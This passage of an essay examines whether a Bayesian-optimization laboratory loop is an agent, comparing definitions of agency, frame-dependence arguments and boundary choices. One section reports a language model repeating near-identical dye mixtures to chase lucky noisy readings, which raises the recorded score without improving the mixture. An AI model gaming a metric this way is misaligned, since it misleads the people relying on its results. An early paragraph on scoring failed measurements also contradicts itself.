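Without intervention, the optimizer would have treated each 180° reading as a real result. Its objective was the distance from 65°, so each false reading would have counted as an error of 115°, and the surrogate model would have predicted worse results for similar mixtures too.

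One such entry would ruin the search in the running example. Suppose the first measurement at temperature 4 fails and the software records it as 0. The surrogate's mean for that temperature drops from 60 to 12, leaving almost no expected improvement there. If the other temperatures repeat their earlier readings, the loop tests temperature 2 once and temperature 5 five more times, then recommends temperature 5. If the software leaves the result blank instead, the loop immediately tests temperature 4 again because its record has not changed.

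A recipe that nobody can make should be recorded with a bad score, because the loop would keep proposing it if the entry were left blank. In the xenon–krypton search, the program scored impossible combinations as zero, and the optimizer learned from those zeros. Only one of the nine starting combinations was possible, compared with 14 of the 21 that the optimizer chose. Giving a failed measurement a bad score is harmful, however, and the optimizer receives the same number in both cases.

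### Misleading numbers from working equipment

An optimizer can also follow a misleading reading when nothing has broken. In the dye loop, the language model eventually attributed its remaining error to noise. It then repeated near-identical mixtures to try for a lucky reading, and for target 3 it ran simulations to find the best way to get one. These repeats could improve the recorded score without improving the mixture. In this respect, the language model resembles the plain loop, whose utility under the causal test is the reading.

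The readings also left out part of what a person would see, because different mixtures can absorb the same amount of light at three wavelengths and different amounts at others. For the second target, the two methods produced visibly different colours with similar readings.

Another computer search in *La Agente Óptima* was for molecules with a rare reversal of two energy levels. The system used a low-compute calculation that ranked the molecules well but failed to reproduce the reversal. The researchers learned this by comparing the results with published values they had hidden from the system.

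A suspicious number may also be correct. The first experiment in the chemistry campaign gave a yield of exactly zero. At the operator's request, the coordinating model examined the raw spectrum and found no sign of the product. A plain loop would have correctly accepted the zero without checking.

### Definitions that ask for more than optimizing

Some recent definitions of an agent exclude systems that only optimize. Applying them to the running example is new.

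Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, sets three minimum requirements. An agent must have a measurable effect on its environment, keep track of the environment's state, and pursue goals that adapt to circumstances, using multi-step planning and "not just optimization". If the loop includes the robot and instrument, it meets the first two requirements because it heats samples and keeps a record. It fails the third because its objective never changes and expected improvement considers only the next experiment. Bayesian optimization that plans several experiments ahead would still have a fixed objective.

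Bent's third requirement, read strictly, also excludes the language model in the dye loop. The model planned several mixtures ahead, but its target stayed the same for all 48.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes agents as persistent, autonomous, goal-directed and active in an open environment. An environment is open if the agent has to interpret observations and tools whose relevance and effects nobody has fully modelled in advance. The loop is persistent, autonomous and goal-directed, at least for the length of a campaign, but its environment is closed because people have already limited its possible actions to five temperatures and its relevant observations to one number.

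Foster also distinguishes executing a policy from generating one. An adaptive controller that adjusts its settings within a fixed structure only executes a policy, and so does the loop, even if it refits its surrogate. Planning software has generated courses of action for decades, but Foster argues that it searches within a model that engineers supply, whereas an agent must also work out what the model should be, including which observations matter. The decision to treat 180° as a missing measurement is a small example of this.

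The language model in the dye loop is again a borderline case. It generated its own approach, but its environment consisted of unnamed numbers and was almost as closed as the Bayesian optimizer's.

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, requires an agent to have five elements: standing intent, situated perception, appraisal of significance, constrained selection and feedback. Partial versions count, but a system missing any element is not an agent, however well it optimizes. The loop has at least partial versions of four. Its objective and budget act as a standing intent, the readings are its perception, the list of five temperatures constrains its selection, and its growing record provides feedback.

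Appraisal means judging what a situation implies for the system's commitments, including its urgency, risk and uncertainty, so that the system can decide whether to act, wait or ask. Expected improvement arguably does some of this, since it estimates the consequences of each temperature and takes uncertainty into account. But the formula only ranks temperatures, so it can't identify a strange reading that might call for checking the instrument instead of running another experiment. The loop therefore fails on appraisal, unless expected improvement counts as a partial version.

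### A real difference or a description of current products

One objection to such definitions is that they describe the language-model products now on sale, and this is clearly true of some companies' definitions. Bent quotes two, from Anthropic and LangChain, that require an agent to include a language model. A plain optimization loop meets neither definition because it has no language model, and a robot trained by trial and error would fail for the same reason. Bent complains that definitions centred on language models overlook much of the research on agents.

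The objection also has some force against Foster, because language models made it practical to interpret tools described in words. Ferreira, who works at Wyrde AI, intends his framework to guide the development of personal assistants that are always present.

However, not every AI product meets these definitions. Ferreira says most current AI agents are still reactive, because they wait for a request or another outside trigger. Foster excludes a language model without memory, and Bent excludes basic chatbots.

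Defenders of these definitions can reply that they mark a real difference in what a system can respond to. The contact-angle campaign supports them, since the optimizer could respond only to the number 180, while the language model could investigate where the number came from. But a programmer could have dealt with that fault in advance. In the search for molecules with reversed energy levels, for example, the program never passed failed evaluations to the optimizer. Programmers can also give an optimizer more to observe. In *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs*, Torresi and Friederich (2025) extend the method to use measurements taken partway through an experiment.

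The difference is that a language model can sometimes handle a fault nobody wrote a rule for. This is a matter of degree, and it depends on access as well as intelligence, as the unnoticed backlight shows. Foster also describes the step from fixed to open-ended procedures as a continuum, which fits this evidence better than a strict minimum does.

A system with a wider range of responses may still not respond reliably to the readings. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) cites a test that a language-model agent passes only if its choices change when someone shuffles the results it receives. The plain loop passes easily, since it changed course when the material was swapped.

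*La Agente Óptima* cites work by Gupta and colleagues in which shuffling the experimental results made almost no difference to a language-model agent's performance, which suggests that the agent was choosing experiments from what it had learned in training. Its performance improved when the researchers added an explicit acquisition function, which a plain Bayesian-optimization loop already has.

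## Whether the verdict depends on where the boundary is drawn

Given the same ten choices, one observer assigned the loop a 0.999998 probability of being an agent and another assigned it 0.08. The causal test found no agent in a single experiment and one agent in a whole campaign. Nothing in the laboratory changed between these verdicts. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this can happen with any system, because nobody can judge agency without first choosing a reference frame.

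### Four choices that come before a verdict

Abel and colleagues take their four conditions for agency largely from *Defining Agency*, by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009). An agent must be an individual separate from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal or norm, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each condition requires a prior choice by the observer.

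Judging individuality requires choosing where to draw a system's boundary. Abel and colleagues repeat Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which could be part of the person or part of what the person is feeling by touch. They credit Anna Harutyunyan's essay *What is an agent?* (2020) for observing that either boundary is plausible.

To judge whether a system is the source of its own actions, an observer has to choose which causal variables to include. A wall that falls over when a wrecking ball hits it isn't the source of its own fall, but a model that leaves out the ball can't show this. Likewise, if a model of the running example leaves out the software, the heater seems to set its own temperatures.

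Goals are harder to identify because every behaviour fits some goal. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with anything a system does, and a broken thermostat that always outputs 20° fits the goal of setting the room to 20°. The controller stuck at temperature 4 likewise fits the goal of staying at 4. Observers therefore need a further principle, such as Dennett's rule that the goal should help them predict something, to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones.

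Whether the loop meets the last condition, adaptivity, depends on whether its code must change or only its choices. There is disagreement about this because a rule that always gives the same answer to the same input is fixed in one sense, but its answers still change when its inputs do.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. Such a proof would also have to show that all four conditions can hold in the same frame, because even if each holds in some frames, one might hold only where another fails. The argument works if observers can make the four choices independently, but they can't always. For example, drawing the boundary around the selection rule alone turns the whole record into an input, so learning from the record can no longer count as a change in the system.

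They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, and their examples support this claim less well. Bohr's stick shows that two boundaries are plausible, but one of them could still predict the person's behaviour better.

### What changes when only the boundary moves

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) gives a mathematical example of boundary dependence from reinforcement learning. A program learns to play video games from the screen and shrinks each image before its neural network processes it. An observer can count the shrinking as part of either the agent or the environment. The program plays identically either way, but some of the quantities that theorists use to describe it change.

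Jiang's smallest example has two equally common situations and only one possible action, which gives a reward of 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second. The learner can't tell the situations apart, and its only hypothesis is that the reward is 0.5. If the boundary leaves the distinction outside the agent's view, this hypothesis is exactly right, and a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5. If the boundary treats the situations as separate states, the hypothesis is wrong in both, and the theorem guarantees only −0.5. The learner does the same thing and receives an average reward of 0.5 in either case.

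The optimal policy can also change with the boundary. So can the Bellman error, which measures how far an estimate of future reward is from agreeing with the next reward plus the next estimate. The average reward of a fixed policy does not change, because anyone can estimate it by running the policy repeatedly, without deciding where the agent ends. (Abel and colleagues cite Jiang's Proposition 10 for boundary dependence, but that proposition is about whether data can confirm a theorem's assumptions.)

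In the running example, if the state available to the agent includes the material's true properties, the optimal policy is to run temperature 4 ten times. If it includes only the readings, a good policy has to test other temperatures too. The plant manager, who treated four of the loop's experiments as slips, was judging the loop by the optimal policy for a system with more information than the loop had. Jiang shows that such a policy can also be useless to imitate. A student who watched an expert run temperature 4 ten times would learn nothing about how to find the best temperature for a new material.

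### Rearranging the same outcomes

Moving a boundary can also be a formal operation. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) represents a division between agent and environment as a matrix. Each row is an option for the agent, each column is a possible environment, and each entry is the resulting world. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* stresses that a row is a way the agent can choose to be, which may be a whole strategy instead of a single action.

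The matrix below applies this to the running example. The columns are the original material and the same material with the behaviour of temperatures 2 and 4 swapped. Each entry is the true value at the recommended temperature.

| Strategy | Original material | Swapped material |
|---|---|---|
| Always recommend 4 | 67 | 60 |
| Always recommend 2 | 60 | 67 |
| Test both and recommend the better | 67 | 67 |
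| Test both and recommend the worse | 60 | 60 |

The material counts as observable if, for any two rows, some row matches one of them when the material is the original and the other when it is swapped. All four rows together meet this condition, but the first two alone don't, because an agent limited to them can't make its recommendation depend on the material.

Once people have installed the software, the optimizer has only the third row (if noise doesn't mislead it). The people had the choice among all four. Garrabrant and colleagues call this kind of narrowing committing, and they treat the agent with fewer options as a subagent of the earlier one. Their framework can show that installing the software removed the other three rows, but it assumes that the agent can choose freely among its rows, so it can't settle whether the optimizer really has a choice.

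Suppose people offer the loop either temperatures 1 and 2 or temperatures 4 and 5, and the loop then recommends the cooler or the hotter of the pair. If the boundary includes the people, the matrix has four rows and two columns, one for each material. If it includes only the optimizer, the matrix has two rows and four columns, because the people's choice is part of the environment. Both matrices contain the same eight outcomes. Garrabrant and colleagues call moving a choice from the agent to the environment externalizing, and the reverse internalizing.

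### Whether the record is part of the loop

The record of results is inside a boundary drawn around the optimizer but outside one drawn around the selection rule. The choice between these boundaries isn't always obvious from a laboratory's setup. In *La Agente Óptima*, for example, a separate service stores the readings.

Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, offer a test of when an environment serves as an agent's memory. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees some different observation came earlier. If Alice folds the corner of a page only after seeing it unfolded, she can infer from a folded corner that she once saw it unfolded. They prove that a history containing an artifact can lose at least one observation without losing any information about the next observation.

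Under one definition, an agent externalizes memory if no agent of the same design with the same or less internal capacity could do as well without the external artifacts. In a test of this definition, simulated agents learned to find a goal in a 13-by-13 grid. An agent with 16 adjustable weights per action that could see the shortest path earned more reward than an agent with 64 that couldn't.

The entry "temperature 1: 57" in the loop's record is an artifact because it guarantees an earlier reading of 57. The selection rule has no memory of its own, so without the record and the surrogate it would receive the same input every time and repeat one temperature for the whole campaign. If we extend Martin and colleagues' definition to a rule that doesn't itself learn, the selection rule's memory is in its environment. The guarantee disappears if someone can alter the record, for example by changing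 57 to 75.

*Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, 2026) reviews an older dispute about whether external memory is part of the agent, using a well-known example from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Inga remembers a museum's address, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers see no important difference between her memory and his notebook. Their critics reply that depending on a notebook doesn't make it part of Otto's mind.

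Harutyunyan and colleagues focus more on how an agent and its surroundings come to work as a unit. They argue that organizing a workspace or writing notes needs a different explanation from seeking reward. A plain loop doesn't organize a workspace or write notes, since its software stores every reading automatically, without selecting which ones to record.

Placing the record inside or outside the boundary makes no difference to predicting the next temperature. The placement matters more after an error, such as 57 being changed to 75 in the record. This damages the system if the record is inside the boundary; otherwise, the system is intact but its environment contains a wrong value. Someone deciding which equipment to protect would probably want the record inside.

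### The criteria at five boundaries

The table below applies the main criteria to the running example at each boundary. The boundary widens from one column to the next. No published work appears to make this comparison.

| Criterion | Selection rule | Optimizer | With robot and instrument | With the people | With the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent beliefs, and the best choice for the next experiment | Passes: its inputs supply the beliefs | Passes if its settings stay fixed | Fails with the surrogate as the belief: noise arises inside | Not defined: nobody can specify the people's workings | Not defined: no inputs |
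| Probability of being an agent | 0.999998: all ten choices match | 0.999998: all ten choices match | 0.9999: nine choices match | Not defined: no list of the people's options | Not defined: no outputs |
| Maximum entropy goal-directedness, for a high value in each sample | 5.4 nats | 5.4 nats | 5.0 nats: its inputs are true values | Not defined: no list of the people's options | Not defined: no decisions affect anything outside |
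| Causal test, one experiment | No agent: fixed rule | No agent: fixed rule | No agent: fixed rule | Agent: people could have written different code | Not defined: no environment to change |
| Causal test, whole campaign | Not defined: the model omits the record, which this boundary puts outside | Agent: pursues the reading | Agent: pursues the reading, or yield if the model omits the reading | Agent: may pursue yield, since people can check the instrument | Not defined: no environment to change |
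| Optimization power | Not defined: makes no recommendation | 2.3 bits: best of five | 2.3 bits: best of five | More, if people excluded worse temperatures | More, if people excluded worse temperatures |
| Flint's test, with temperature 4 as the target | Not defined: sample outside | Not defined: sample outside | Not defined: sample outside | Not defined: sample outside | Passes: recovers from a false reading |

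No boundary gives a verdict on every criterion. Most of the criteria compare what enters a system with what leaves it, so they cannot be applied when the boundary includes everything, which is the boundary Flint's definition requires.

In the first row, the verdict changes when the system includes the instrument, because the instrument's noise is then no longer part of the input. The selection rule passes more easily because its inputs already contain the beliefs, so it only has to choose the best next experiment.

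The second row hardly changes. With the instrument inside the boundary, the statistician has to predict the temperatures from the true values 57, 60, 57, 67 and 63 instead of the readings. His learner then matches nine of the loop's ten choices, differing only at the fifth experiment, where temperature 2 scores 0.841 and a repeat of temperature 4 scores 0.835. The probability of agency falls from 0.999998 to 0.9999. The programmer, who used the loop's own code as her device description, got 0.08 without moving the boundary. On this criterion, the set of competing descriptions affects the probability far more than the boundary does.

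Goal-directedness drops from 5.4 to 5.0 nats for the same reason. The measure now predicts the loop's choices from true values, which the software never received.

The causal verdict on one experiment changes for a different reason. The people who wrote the code, like a thermostat's designers, could have written it differently if they had known about a change in the chemistry.

### Boundary, time scale and variables

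The causal model of one experiment includes the record as an input, while the model of the campaign covers a longer time scale and leaves the record out. The two causal rows therefore don't show that the longer time scale alone turns the optimizer into an agent.

With the boundary fixed at the optimizer, the causal verdict changes when the record before each choice is left out of the model's variables. With the record included, even the whole campaign contains no agent, whereas without it, the tenth experiment alone shows a response to the chemistry.

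Time scale still matters in two ways. In every model, the first experiment can't respond to the chemistry because no reading comes before it. The same optimizer can also pass Biehl and Virgo's test when judged on the next experiment but fail it when judged on the whole campaign.

The choice of variables can also change which goal the loop seems to have, even when the system stays the same. For example, the loop may seem to pursue yield only because the model omits the instrument's reading. This is easy to mistake for the effect of a wider boundary, because a modeller who includes the instrument in the system may then leave its reading out of the model.

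Garrabrant and colleagues have separate operations for two of these changes. Externalizing moves a choice across the boundary, whereas coarsening merges worlds that a description no longer distinguishes. For example, if the earlier matrix has only the row that recommends the better temperature, and its entries give only the value, both columns contain 67. The matrix then reduces to a single number. The boundary hasn't moved, but the description no longer shows that the loop recommended different temperatures for different materials.

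### Whether agency is only in the observer's eye

Rajcic and Søgaard concluded from similar examples that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One might go further and say that the loop's agency exists only in the observer's interpretation.

*Defining Agency* requires a system to define its own individuality, so that the boundary doesn't depend on an observer. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) adds that if a system needs an outside agent to separate it from its environment, an infinite regress follows, presumably because that agent would need yet another agent to draw the boundary around it. The regress is a problem if drawing the boundary creates the agent, but less so if the observer only describes existing connections, such as the wire that carries readings to the software.

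One approach tries to determine the boundary from those connections alone by looking for a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates a system statistically from everything else. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein use this idea to locate the boundaries of the mind, and find that these boundaries are nested and sometimes include things in the environment. The loop has nested blankets too. The selection rule's inputs and output form one, the readings and chosen temperatures form another, and the heat and the sample's response form a third. The criterion therefore gives several good boundaries rather than one. *A Matter of Time* (2026) argues that Markov blankets only redescribe a system in terms of probability, and that agency depends on how the system maintains its own organization. The loop would probably fail that standard, because people maintain the loop.

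Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, looks instead for patterns in which every part makes every other part more probable. His measure compares the probability of the whole pattern with the product of the probabilities of its parts, and takes the lowest result over all ways of dividing it. Here is a small application to the loop. Suppose a material is equally likely to do best at temperature 2 or temperature 4, and the loop recommends the right one 90 per cent of the time and the other one otherwise. The pattern "best at 4, recommends 4" then has a probability of 0.45, and each of its two parts has a probability of 0.5, so it scores

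$$\log_2 \frac{0.45}{0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.85 \text{ bits}.$$

A controller stuck at temperature 4 scores zero, because its recommendation is equally likely with either material. The measure therefore separates the stuck controller from the material but groups the loop with the material. This makes it awkward to use for finding where the loop ends, because the better the loop learns about its material, the more strongly the measure groups the two together. Biehl doesn't treat every such pattern as an agent, and notes that soap bubbles are also patterns of this kind.

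The search for one natural boundary around the loop has therefore not succeeded, but a judgement can depend on the frame without being arbitrary. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) gives an example using empowerment, a measure of how much a system's available actions can affect what happens outside it. When a fixed external schedule drives a simulated system, an observer who mistakes the schedule for the system's own choices calculates an empowerment of 1 bit, while the correct model gives zero.

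An observer can make the same mistake about the fixed grid by treating its listed temperatures as choices it could make differently. The grid then seems to have up to 2.3 bits of control over the next sample's temperature, but on its own it has none, because the list permits only one temperature at each step. If the boundary includes the people who wrote the list, the 2.3 bits are real, because they could have written a different one. Tsiokos accepts that such measures depend on the chosen outcome and time horizon, but the observer's model can still be wrong after both are specified.

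Frames also differ in how well they predict, and Abel and colleagues suggest predictive power as one possible principle for choosing among them. For the loop, we can measure this by counting the bits the statistician needs to specify the ten choices.

| What the observer knows before each choice | Bits needed for ten choices |
|---|---|
| The surrogate's predictions and the best reading | 3.5 |
| All earlier readings | 3.5 |
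| The true values of the earlier samples | 8.8 |
| Only how often each temperature occurs, after fitting | 22.3 |

The boundaries around the selection rule and the optimizer, shown in the first two rows, tie at 3.5 bits. But the optimizer boundary needs only one new number after each experiment, while the selection-rule boundary needs somebody to run the surrogate, so the optimizer boundary is the best of the five for predicting temperatures. It is a poor choice for predicting sample quality, because a pump can fail without any change in the software. Predictive power therefore narrows the choice of frame only after someone has said what they want to predict.

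### Two findings that might hold in every frame

Jiang found that a fixed policy's average reward doesn't depend on where the boundary is drawn. Two findings about the loop might likewise hold for every boundary that contains the optimizer.

The loop's choices depend on the reading that the software scores, whether we count the instrument, the people or the sample as part of the system. For example, lowering only the fourth reading, from 70 to 60, moves the fifth experiment from temperature 4 to temperature 2. Some changes have no effect, since a slight change may leave the ranking as it was, and the tenth reading comes too late to affect any experiment. We can't state this dependence in a frame that leaves the reading out of its variables, but the dependence still holds.

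This finding also distinguishes the loop from the comparison methods. The fixed grid, random search and the stuck controller do not change their next experiment when a reading changes.

The other candidate is that the choices don't depend on anything that never reaches the surrogate or its record, such as battery life or an untested temperature that would yield 90. In a real laboratory, a software update or a new random seed could also change the choices, so the finding holds only for a fixed program with fixed settings. The finding doesn't separate the loop from the other methods, since a stuck controller's output doesn't depend on any information, whether or not it reaches the controller.

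Both findings remain true when the boundary changes only if they refer to the optimizer's choices. They can fail if they refer to "the system" instead, because a system that includes people can also choose to stop the campaign, replace the instrument or set a new objective. People might make any of these choices because of a burning smell that the software can't detect, or they might refuse to act on a reading they consider impossible.

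The strong conclusion therefore overstates the observer's role. Observers choose where to draw the boundary, but that choice doesn't change how the fourth reading affects the fifth experiment. Observers who agree on every such fact could still disagree about whether the loop is an agent, because the criteria for agency have different requirements.

### An optimizer with a language-model supervisor

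Suppose a language model supervises the loop in the running example, as one did in *La Agente Óptima*. The model can delete false entries from the record, such as a 0 that the software stored for a failed measurement.

If we draw the boundary around the optimizer, the supervisor belongs to the environment and the optimizer's column in the table stays the same. The optimizer still receives a record and returns a temperature, and the deletion is just a change in its input. Garrabrant and colleagues would say this frame externalizes the supervisor's choices.

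A boundary around both programs gives different results:

- **Consistent beliefs:** nobody can yet read a language model's beliefs from its internal states well enough to check every update against Bayes' rule, so Biehl and Virgo's test has no verdict.
- **Probability of agency and goal-directedness:** both need a list of options, and the supervisor can write any message or program. If an observer allows it only to continue, correct the record or stop, each such decision can add at most $\log 3 \approx 1.1$ nats of goal-directedness.
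- **Causal test, one experiment:** the combined system can count as an agent, because a faulty instrument can lead the supervisor to change how the software turns measurements into temperatures.

The last result also depends on which variables the causal model includes. The supervisor reads a transcript of the campaign, and its trained weights normally stay fixed while it works. If the causal model includes the transcript as an input, the supervisor is a fixed rule, and the causal test finds no agent in a single experiment. The transcript plays the same role for the supervisor as the record does for the optimizer.

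The number of agents in a whole campaign can also change. A supervisor that deletes a false 0 may be optimizing for the sample's actual property, while the optimizer still optimizes for the recorded value. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm might then find two agents instead of one, but someone would have to check how the supervisor responds when the instrument's reading doesn't match the sample's actual property.

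The optimizer's choices still depend on the scored reading and don't account for anything that never reaches its surrogate or record. The combined system can take more into account, such as an error message or a remark from the operator, but it also can't account for what goes undetected, such as the backlight in the contact-angle campaign.
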